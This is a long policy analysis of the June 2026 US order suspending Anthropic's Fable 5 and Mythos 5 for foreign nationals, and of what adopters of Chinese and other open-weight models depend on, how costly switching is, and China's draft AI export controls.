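On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for work on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

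The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, a Chinese model could still give foreigners the ability that had worried officials.

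Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, and that his department could reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

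OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". This limit seems to have been short too, since on 9 July the website that published AFP's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026) ran the headline "OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze".

### Why a downloaded copy keeps working

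Suppose the housing office is outside the United States and its chatbot uses Fable through an API. Before answering each question, the service checks whether the office's account may use the model. Anthropic can cut the office off just by refusing its requests. The office's own software would still work, but it would have no answer to send the tenant.

The office could lose its chatbot even if it had never dealt with Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the order could reach any product that sends requests to these models in the background. The order could also affect American companies with foreign staff, because letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" under US export law.

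American export controls restrict what suppliers can provide. Chavez (2026) explains in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that the Commerce Department can bar supply to a particular country, to a category of users or for a particular use. If the office has already downloaded Qwen and runs it on its own server, it needs nothing more from the developer to keep using the model. A government could still ban the office from using it, but would need authority over the office and would have to find the copy to enforce the ban.

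According to the argument from reliable access, an organisation that can't tolerate a sudden interruption should have a copy of a model that nobody else can switch off. This is a good argument for open weights, but it applies as well to Google's Gemma or Nvidia's Nemotron as to Qwen. It doesn't apply to a Chinese model used through DeepSeek's API or Huawei's cloud, because those companies can refuse requests as easily as Anthropic can.

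A downloaded copy also doesn't guarantee access to a better model later. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP in an article republished by eNCA that China, too, would want to keep models as powerful as Mythos closed if they were seen as dangerous. Beijing has since held talks about restricting its own models. The risk of an American cut-off is therefore a reason to choose a Chinese model only when the adopter wants a downloadable model and finds Western downloadable models too weak for the job.

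### What foreign leaders wanted

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they didn't "build out and diversify". He also said it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

European politicians were blunter. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can shut off infrastructure if they control it. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had published proposals to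 reduce the EU's technological dependence, so the order added urgency to an existing policy.

None of these proposals was to switch to Chinese models. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, ruled out that solution in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), which calls Europe's over-reliance on "American or Chinese models" a "first-order vulnerability" and urges France and Europe to develop frontier models, those among the most capable in the world. In South Korea, the founder of the AI start-up Upstage likewise called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible.

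Other leaders wanted to regain access to American models. French President Emmanuel Macron led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives about supplying the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would have replaced one American supplier with another. Chavez suggests allies may want "access rather than exit", but expects some to turn to Chinese AI eventually if Washington doesn't limit its power to cut them off.

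Public statements may understate the interest in Chinese models, because European ministers have political reasons not to recommend them. Four days after the order, Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, predicted that governments and companies would explore Chinese open models alongside those of France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

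### Singapore's answer to parliament

Kenneth Tiong, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked the government whether the country needed continued access to frontier models and how it would secure that access against further American restrictions. Tiong also asked, if Singapore didn't need that access, what the alternatives were and how far behind the frontier would be acceptable.

In a written answer on 7 July, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, said that frontier models were helpful for specific purposes such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these were "a small proportion of AI demand". It said capable models were already available for most uses in government, industry and research. The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access to frontier models, and said Singapore should be "realistic" and make the most of the models it could still get.

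MDDI planned to reduce the risk by working with several providers and arguing internationally for an open AI ecosystem. It didn't specify an acceptable lag, and it didn't mention Chinese models or SEA-LION.

The answer only modestly supports the argument from reliable access. A government that rarely needs a frontier model loses little when Washington withdraws one. It can also manage with an open model some months behind, but that model could come from Google or Nvidia as easily as from Alibaba. Having several providers would help less if all were American, since Washington restricted models from two rival companies in the same month. MDDI didn't say whether its range of providers had to include one from outside the United States.

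### Which choices came first?

Most of the choices described so far came before the order.

| Date | Choice | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huawei promotes DeepSeek in Johannesburg | 13 months before |
| October 2025 | Airbnb's chief executive says it relies heavily on Qwen | 8 months before |
| November 2025 | Alibaba announces Singapore's Qwen-based model | 7 months before |
| March 2026 | Anysphere releases Composer 2, built on Kimi | 3 months before |
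| May 2026 | AI Singapore builds its main new model on Qwen3.6 | 1 month before |
| July 2026 | DoorDash announces that it uses Kimi with Fable 5 | 1 month after |
| September 2026 | AI Singapore builds new models on Nvidia's Nemotron | 3 months after |

Chinese open models' share of use worldwide had also already risen from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in August 2025, according to a report by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Arab News' *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese*.

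Adopters could have feared a cut-off before this one happened. In 2019 the American company Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an order from President Trump, and the French council notes that a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under sanctions imposed in 2025. Singapore was already talking of "sovereign capabilities" in 2023, but AI Singapore later built on Llama and Gemma. If it worried about American suppliers, it evidently didn't think it had to avoid their open models.

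Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that until June 2026, American export controls on AI had mainly targeted chips and other hardware. Gordon writes that China's drive for technological self-sufficiency picked up after Washington restricted sales of advanced chips in 2022. The controls may therefore help explain why Huawei had a service to sell in Africa that ran on its own chips, but not why an African company would buy it.

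OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their models in mainland China or Hong Kong, which gives companies in Hong Kong a direct reason to use Qwen or DeepSeek. Companies elsewhere may have learned from this restriction that access can depend on a customer's location. There is no sign that the restriction influenced AI Singapore, which was working closely with Google at the time.

### Who changed course afterwards?

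American companies' use of Chinese AI surged in June, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. These companies had lost Fable too, so they had a reason to look for alternatives. But the article explains only one company's shift, that of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which turned to GLM and Kimi because of soaring fees.

The timing makes it hard to tell whether companies tried GLM-5.2 because they feared losing American models or because of its performance and low price. Z.ai released it the day after Anthropic switched Fable off, and its founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable", Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*. On one test of agents, GLM-5.2 came within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 at about a fifth of the cost, according to Politis' *US Curbs on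 Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, so companies might well have tried it in June even if Fable had stayed online.

AFP reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. At most 18 days of that period came after the order, so the order can't have caused the whole decline.

In Europe, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the software company ChapsVision told Reuters that their companies already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Marchandon reports in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* that the restrictions were pushing major European companies to diversify faster. This is the best evidence that the order affected foreign companies' plans, though it is more about using several suppliers than about preferring Chinese ones.

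Cohere, which sells models that customers can run on their own systems, also claimed to benefit. Its head of AI, Joelle Pineau, said governments and companies had contacted the company immediately and the phone had been "ringing constantly", according to osna.fm's *Anthropic US Restrictions Propel Global Demand for Non-American AI Competitors*. She was promoting the company and named no new customers.

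The two later choices in the table also give little sign that buyers were leaving American suppliers. DoorDash announced on 6 July that it was sending its harder code reviews to Fable, which had been back online for only five days. AI Singapore switched from a Chinese base model to an American one, Nemotron, though Nemotron's weights are open, so Washington can't switch off AI Singapore's copy. The reports on the order's effects include no example of a foreign government replacing an American model with a Chinese one because of the order.

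### The case for staying with American models

Fable had been public for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Customers could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime, and Fable returned in under three weeks. The order was not aimed at Europe or any other region. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the episode was a security problem in need of better governance, not a "kill switch" for Europe.

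American developers also still had the strongest models. DeepSeek estimated in 2026 that it was three to six months behind the frontier, and Gordon puts DeepSeek's V4 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, which came out in February and March. A company doing difficult research or security work might lose more by giving up Fable permanently than by going through another interruption.

Most buyers did not leave American models. *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American businesses' AI purchases in August, even as Chinese models gained ground. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale in September but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

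But nobody knew on 12 June that the interruption would be short. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick kept the power to repeat it. A hospital or a bank might reasonably pay for a backup even if it expected never to need it. An open model on its own server could be that backup for routine work. For a few jobs, though, no open model could fully replace Fable or Mythos, so the organisations that the order hurt most had the least to gain from switching to a Chinese model.

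## What do adopters still depend on once they have the weights?

An adopter that runs downloaded weights on its own computers can keep using the model even if the Chinese developer cuts off all contact. It still depends on others for better models and chips, and often for hosting. Customers of Huawei's cloud or DeepSeek's API have no copy of the weights and could lose their service, though another host could offer them the same model. Switching to a different model can require anything from changing a few lines of code to about six months of work.

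### The layers

The housing office's chatbot needs much more than a file of weights, and different parties control the parts.

| Layer | Who controls it | What stops if they withdraw | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The adopter | Nothing | Never |
| Licence | The developer | Free use of later versions | At the next release |
| Future versions | The developer | Improvements to the model | Over months |
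| Teacher model | The adopter if it has a copy, otherwise the developer | Further distillation | At the next retraining |
| Serving software | Open-source programmers or the host | Repairs and support for new models | Over months |
| Hosting | The adopter or a cloud company | The chatbot | At once or after a notice period |
| Chips | Manufacturers and the governments that regulate them | Expansion and replacement | When demand grows or chips fail |
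| Supplier's engineers | The supplier | Help with training and faults | At the next problem |

A developer can choose a stricter licence for its next model, but it can't easily take back the permission it gave for an old one. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba used for Qwen3, describes its grant of copyright permission as irrevocable. It also covers patents, unlike the MIT licence on DeepSeek-R1, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires a credit in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a separate "Kimi K3 License", according to ComplexDiscovery. A company that built its product on K2 can keep using it, but has to accept the new terms to use K3.

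Adopters may also depend on a separate teacher model, which is used to train the model they run and can be much larger. For its Qwen-based model of May 2026, AI Singapore used logit distillation, in which the smaller model learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher assigns 60% to "flat" and 30% to "house", training moves the smaller model towards the same percentages. Companies that sell closed models through an API reveal few or none of these probabilities, so in practice the method requires the teacher's weights. At 16 bits each, the teacher's 397 billion weights take up about 794 GB, enough to fill ten GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, while the finished model needs only one. If Alibaba stopped publishing large models, AI Singapore could keep using this teacher, but it would become outdated.

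AI Singapore's instructions for running the model use vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that load the weights and answer requests. An adopter can keep copies of these too, but new models often need new software. AI Singapore's model requires a recent version of Hugging Face's Transformers library, and one common method of speeding up a model works only with some versions.

Singapore's model, which is built on a Chinese one, ran on American chips, Nvidia's H100 and H200, in the speed tests AI Singapore published. If the US government blocked further sales, the installed chips would keep working, but their owner couldn't buy more or replace broken ones.

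### Four arrangements

The same layers look very different for a national programme and for a start-up with an API key.

| | Singapore's Qwen-based SEA-LION | Company running Kimi or Qwen itself or on an American cloud | Customer of Huawei Cloud's DeepSeek | User of DeepSeek's own API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose copy answers requests | The operator's or its host's | The company's or its host's | Huawei's | DeepSeek's |
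| Chips | Nvidia in published tests | The company's or host's choice | Almost certainly Huawei's Ascend | DeepSeek's choice |
| Role of the supplier's engineers | Alibaba helped train an earlier version | None required | Huawei runs the service | DeepSeek runs the service |
| If the Chinese supplier withdraws | The model keeps working | The model keeps working | The service ends, normally after 30 days' notice | The service ends when DeepSeek refuses requests |
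| Nearest fallback | SEA-LION versions built on Gemma or Nemotron | Another open model or a closed one | The same DeepSeek model on another host | The same DeepSeek model on another host |

Customers in the last two columns are the most exposed, but they can switch to another company that sells the same model, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Customers of closed models lack this option. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sarvam, an Indian lab with backing to build a sovereign model, faced a backlash in India for reselling DeepSeek.

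A customer should be able to leave Huawei's token service about as quickly as it joined, if the next host also accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The customer changes the address and the secret key, and its prompts should still work. The answers may differ slightly if the new host has compressed the weights.

The Johannesburg insurer would have more to move if it left Huawei and also kept its archive, databases and claims software there. If it had fine-tuned DeepSeek on Huawei's machines, it would need to export the altered weights or repeat the fine-tuning elsewhere. These other services could make Huawei harder to leave than the model does.

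### How a frozen model ages

Weights don't degrade over time, so a copy of Qwen that the housing office kept until 2030 would answer a question as well as it did in 2026. But tenants and staff would compare it with newer models, and by then it might look poor.

DeepSeek-R1 aged quickly. It came out in January 2025, and by 4 December it was 22nd among the 25 open models in a ranking reproduced by Meinhardt and colleagues. It scored 1373, while the top open model, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 from September, scored 1442. The ranking uses Elo scores, a system from chess, in which the difference between two scores predicts how often one side wins:

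expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A difference of 69 points means that users comparing the two models' answers would have preferred GLM-4.6 about 60% of the time. R1 had fallen far in the ranking but was still often good enough. The gap was wider on an index that combines ten tests, where R1 scored 48 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 66.

Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024, Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025, so Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 were each its newest generation for between three and eight months. An adopter that spends months adapting a model uses up much of that time before it has a product. AI Singapore released its first model built on Qwen3 about seven months after Qwen3 came out. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 ten days after DoorDash announced that it was using K2.6.

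Moving to the next version can also require more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6, according to Moonshot documentation cited by ComplexDiscovery. At 4 bits per weight, K3 would take up about 1.4 TB. That would require 18 GPUs with 80 GB each, compared with eight for K2.6, and raise the rent from $20 to $45 an hour. An adopter that owns eight of these GPUs could download K3 for free but couldn't run it on them at that precision.

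Flaws also stay in a frozen model until its owner deals with them. If somebody finds a new way to trick a closed model into giving dangerous advice, its developer can change the model or its filters for every customer at once. Nobody can do this for downloaded copies, so the housing office would have to hear about the flaw and then install a newer version, fine-tune its copy or filter the questions and answers. AI Singapore tells users of its May model to fine-tune it for safety themselves, which a small office may not know how to do.

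The model's knowledge also goes out of date. If the rules on rent increases change after its training, the chatbot may give tenants the old ones as if they were current. The office can fix much of this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which its software adds the current rules to each question. That works for facts someone can look up, but less well for a broad skill such as writing code with a new programming tool.

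A model's age matters much less for some jobs than for others. Airbnb's model can go on summarising support cases for years without knowing about recent events, but Anysphere sells a coding model to programmers who can quickly try a rival's, so it regularly needs a strong new base model.

### What switching bases involves

Suppose the housing office wants to replace its fine-tuned Qwen with Google's Gemma. Its tuned weights won't work in Gemma, because fine-tuning adjusts the numbers in one specific network, and Gemma's network has different numbers arranged differently. The office would have to train again, but it could reuse its old training letters and test questions if it kept them and has the right to use them. A set of answers written by the staff is therefore more useful in the long term than the tuned weights.

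A prompt instruction that worked with one model may also fail with its successor, even when both come from the same developer. In Qwen3, users could turn off step-by-step reasoning with a short command in the prompt. According to notes in AI Singapore's sample code, this command doesn't work with Qwen3.6, so programmers have to use a separate setting.

Integrations can also break, because different models use different formats to call outside tools. In one of AI Singapore's examples, a program should search for flats in Tampines, a district of Singapore, and estimate the loan repayments. The published output contains only the district, flat size and budget to search for. Apparently the program didn't recognise the model's output as a search request and printed it as the final answer. An adopter would need to catch this kind of failure before releasing the program to the public.

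*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio adapts its prompts when it moves to a new model. Its engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts for those that fail, and test again until all pass. They then check the company's current workload. If anything fails there, they add it to the test set and start over. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this routine cut later ones to a couple of weeks. These migrations were to new versions of a model, so switching to another developer's model could take longer.

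*When the Model Retires* (2026) measures the programming work in open-source applications that changed models. Of these applications, 78% only sent prompts to a model.

| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

The order is more reliable than the exact figures. Fine-tuned applications made up only 2% of the migrations, and in a smaller, hand-checked sample, the three more complex types needed between 224 and 411 changed lines. Line counts also leave out much of the work. A six-line change written in ten minutes may take three weeks to test, and the counts don't include new training or a security department's approval.

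Developers could make switching easier by putting a layer of software between the application and the model, so that a change of model affects only one place. Only about one migration in 25 introduced such a layer. In 94% of migrations, developers had to change the application's source code because the model's name was written directly into it.

### The chairmen's warning

The two House chairmen write in the foreword to their November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that replacing products derived from Chinese models "can take months of work". That is a fair estimate for deeply embedded models, and it fits Tursio's first migration and DoorDash's six-month estimate for one embedded model. It is too long for the more common cases. DoorDash expected to replace most of its other models almost immediately, and an application that only sends prompts may need just a few edits.

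News coverage made the warning sound more severe. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that removing entrenched Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword gives those figures for earlier foreign equipment, including Huawei's and ZTE's, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. A company can replace a model from an office, without sending a crew to a tower as it would to replace a radio.

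The chairmen's argument that the models are hard to find is stronger. A company can rename a derivative of a model and build it into a product that other companies buy, as Anysphere did with Kimi in Composer 2. A hospital might have a dozen products from contractors and no record of which models they use, so finding the models could take longer than replacing them.

Anysphere may soon provide a better test of how hard it is to switch models. Constantin reports that the company told the committees it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but had made no decision and set no timetable. Replacing the model under Composer 2 would be harder than replacing one behind a chatbot with a few prompts, because Anysphere built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further on code and would have to repeat that training on another base model.

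The harm from a six-month replacement also depends on whether the old model still works in the meantime. If Moonshot cut all ties with DoorDash tomorrow, DoorDash could keep running its copy of Kimi while paying its engineers to prepare another model. An adopter that relied on a service with no other host would go six months without the product if that service disappeared overnight. A government ban on using the model would remove the advantage of having a copy, since the adopter would have to stop running it.

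### Compared with a closed American model

Customers of closed models have to switch models regularly, even when relations with the supplier are good. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that developers withdraw closed models on a roughly 12-month cycle. Customers then have to move every product built on the old model to another one before the old model disappears from the hosting platform. Adopters with open weights can skip a generation or keep using an old model for as long as it meets their needs.

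A closed model's developer also decides where to offer it and at what price, and the American order of June 2026 showed that a government can stop access immediately. Unlike an open model's customers, who can look for another host, a closed model's customers can turn only to the developer's approved partners. An order covering the model itself, like the one in June, stops those partners from offering it too.

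The Takshashila Institution describes how the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic are tying their models closely to their own "harness", the software that controls what an agent can see, remember and do. Customers may find the harness hard to replace. A company that gives such an agent access to its email, files and passwords will have to rebuild more than a few prompts if it switches. Chinese developers could also sell models tied to a harness, and publishing the weights wouldn't make the harness open.

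In return, the closed developer repairs flaws, buys chips and keeps the service running, and its best models are usually stronger than open-weight ones. If the housing office downloads open weights instead, it gains control of the model but also takes on all the maintenance. A closed model at a domestic provider's data centre might well be the safer choice if nobody on the office's staff can look after a server.

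### The dispute over lasting dependence

The argument that dependence will last starts with wide adoption. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that use of Chinese models helps their developers improve them, which attracts more users. American companies could then lose the ability to set technical standards even if their best models remained ahead. As examples of Chinese influence, Luong cites two features that DeepSeek helped popularise and that are now standard in leading models: mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each token, and step-by-step reasoning.

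The House chairmen see a deliberate plan to make adopters dependent. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quotation is good evidence that people in the Chinese system hope for dependence, but it doesn't show that adopters have become dependent.

Meinhardt and colleagues argue that good open models may reduce reliance on American companies' APIs. Adopters can run the models on a cloud they trust, which also greatly reduces the risk to their data.

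Singapore's experience mostly supports this second view. AI Singapore had a Nemotron-based model four months after its last Qwen-based one. The new model had weak results in some languages, but AI Singapore kept most of its data and tests. The Qwen version also shows little sign of Chinese standards beyond the model's design and tokenizer. Its published setup uses Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's request format. AI Singapore wrote or adapted many of the tests itself, and the conversation test uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge.

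The American companies also fit it fairly well. Airbnb and DoorDash pay no Chinese developer, and Alibaba and Moonshot can learn little from their private use unless the two companies publish their changes or report problems. Luong's loop should work better when adopters publish derivatives or use the developers' own services, where the developers can see what customers ask for. But Airbnb and DoorDash still need new models, and if they gave up Chinese ones, they would have to accept weaker open models for some jobs or pay more for closed ones.

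Huawei's customers best support the prediction of lasting dependence, because Huawei can sell them storage, databases and computing along with the model. A user of DeepSeek's API depends on one company for the service, but could probably leave within days if it had built little else around the API. The right to switch hosts is less useful for very large models, because few companies outside the big cloud providers can spare the 18 GPUs needed to run one copy of K3. Stricter licences could further reduce the number of available hosts.

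The Takshashila Institution considers customers locked in if they would stay even after the free models stopped, because rewriting their software, retraining their models and moving their systems would cost too much. In August 2026 it judged that this condition was "not yet met", and that the Chinese cloud business would have to grow at its current rate for another 12 to 18 months to meet it. The four arrangements support that judgment, though the evidence on Huawei's customers is thin.

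Dependence on the supply of future models is harder to escape. The Takshashila analysts note that solar panels keep producing electricity after their manufacturer stops exporting, but AI systems need continuing updates. An adopter can replace Moonshot with Alibaba or DeepSeek, but the Chinese government has authority over all three. If it stopped them from publishing new weights, adopters would have to wait for developers elsewhere to catch up. According to the analysts, a delay of a few months would give Beijing little leverage, while one of 12 to 18 months would give it real bargaining power over countries that had built on Chinese models.

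## Could China stop the supply of new open models?

China's government can stop its developers from publishing new weights, but had not done so by late October 2026. After talks that summer about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, the government proposed requiring an export licence for these models, which it would grant automatically for open releases. A more immediate risk for adopters is that developers will keep their best models closed to earn more from them.

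### The summer talks

In June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met with technology companies about restricting overseas access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, names Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance among the companies present. Officials from the state planning agency also attended. Two of Reuters' three sources said the meetings covered limits on both closed and open models. The scope was undecided, and the limits might apply only to future models.

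According to one source, officials also discussed restricting who could fund AI start-ups and making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The second idea would help enforce a ban on publishing weights, because a single employee could defeat the ban by posting the file online.

All three sources were anonymous, and neither the government nor the companies replied to Reuters. But the *Financial Times* reported similar consultations on 21 July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). In October the ministry published draft rules on the same subject.

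### The October draft

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which translates parts of the draft, reports that a large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
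- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first limit is high. By the rule of six used above for Singapore's model, Alibaba's training of Qwen3-32B took

6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a fourteenth of the limit. At the chip speed and price assumed for that model, 10²⁶ operations would take 69 million GPU-hours and cost about $210 million. The Takshashila Institution puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million, so this test would probably catch only the largest training runs.

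Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the second limit, while Kimi K2.6, with one trillion, is well under it. It is harder to predict which models would meet the third test, because a small model could meet it by being unusually good, and any model would stop meeting it once ten others had overtaken it. A developer without a licence might only have to wait until then, provided the model was under the other two limits.

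The ministries would ban exports of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese data law, and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. They would also ban technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence for AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. General-purpose models can do some of this too. Anthropic said in June that Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities that had alarmed American officials. How the rules applied to such a model would depend largely on whether Chinese officials treated it as a coding assistant or a hacking tool.

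The controls are much looser for open releases. A commerce ministry spokesperson said these would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could export almost as soon as they had reported the release, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, access through APIs, apps and websites, or small versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a developer using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

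A foreign company could keep sending requests to DeepSeek's API without any export licence. Publishing the weights of a restricted model would let that company stop depending on DeepSeek, but DeepSeek would first have to get a licence through a government system. The licence may be automatic now, but the ministry would know about each release in advance and could later slow the process or start refusing applications.

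### The first registrations

One part of the policy took effect immediately, requiring companies to register from 16 October before exporting any technology on the draft list. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out that the requirement applied even to exports already under way, but that export control usually doesn't mean an export ban.

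Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open releases and overseas licensing. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced the registrations and said AI companies could carry on business "as usual" (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered, Token Runner reports. The registration covers some of its recent models and some unreleased ones, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by 22 October, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported.

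An analyst quoted by 凤凰网 expected the registrations to reassure foreign customers who had held back because they were unsure of the rules. The founder of a Chinese start-up said smaller companies had been cautious because they had to judge for themselves what they could export. Clearer rules could therefore increase exports. But the registrations are easy cases, and they don't show what the ministry would do about a model it wanted to keep in China.

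The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft. Token Runner found no final list on the ministry's website on 28 October.

### The three-tier proposal

Some Chinese legal scholars had already suggested stricter rules. In May 2026, the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing the technology into three tiers. Cheung and Wang (2026) describe the proposal in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. The October draft has a rough equivalent for each tier.

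| Tier | Chen's proposal | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose technology | Developers file with the regulator | No licence for most technology |
| Strategic and frontier technology | Export controls and a security assessment | Automatic licence for open releases |
| Core technology affecting national security | No open release, or a limited one under strict control | Export ban for certain data and uses |

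Under Chen's scheme, a small translation model would need only a filing, while a new model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable would have to pass a security assessment. The most sensitive models could be restricted to domestic use. As of August 2026, the scheme was only a proposal, though Yuyuan Tantian had begun explaining the idea to the public in late July.

The ministries' draft is milder than Chen's scheme in the middle tier, where it replaces the security assessment with an automatic licence. It also defines the top tier mainly by a model's training data or purpose, so a developer could still publish an extremely capable general-purpose model. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish because the weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The strongest coding models, which a company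 like Anysphere most wants, might be among the first on the list.

### Why Beijing might keep models open

The most common explanation for why Chinese developers publish their models is a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. They argue that publishing models partly makes up for the shortage, because developers around the world then improve them.

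Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in an interview cited by the Takshashila Institution that publishing weights doesn't help improve the base model but does help find customers who build on it.

The Takshashila analysts also reject the argument that Chinese developers publish weights because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. They point out that Alibaba has the largest cloud business in China and publishes the most models. The pattern isn't entirely consistent, though, because ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, as Alibaba does with some of its own.

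Openness also helps Chinese chipmakers, which can adapt their hardware and software to a model once they have the weights. They are still far behind Nvidia, as Liang said it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Cheung and Wang add that China's government, banks and armed forces need weights they can run offline on classified data, without relying on a supplier that could cut them off.

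Neither of these reasons requires publishing weights abroad. Alibaba could give its weights to Huawei or a Chinese ministry under a private contract, though it would be harder to reach every small chipmaker and university that way.

Influence abroad and foreign customers are stronger reasons for China to keep releasing open models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries using these models will also accept the technical standards and governance rules that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Under the October draft, members of China's new AI cooperation organisation would get extra support with imports of Chinese technology. The developers also need customers' trust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said a Chinese company had to publish its models to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Airbnb's arrangement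 supports Li's claim, since it uses Qwen only on computers in the United States.

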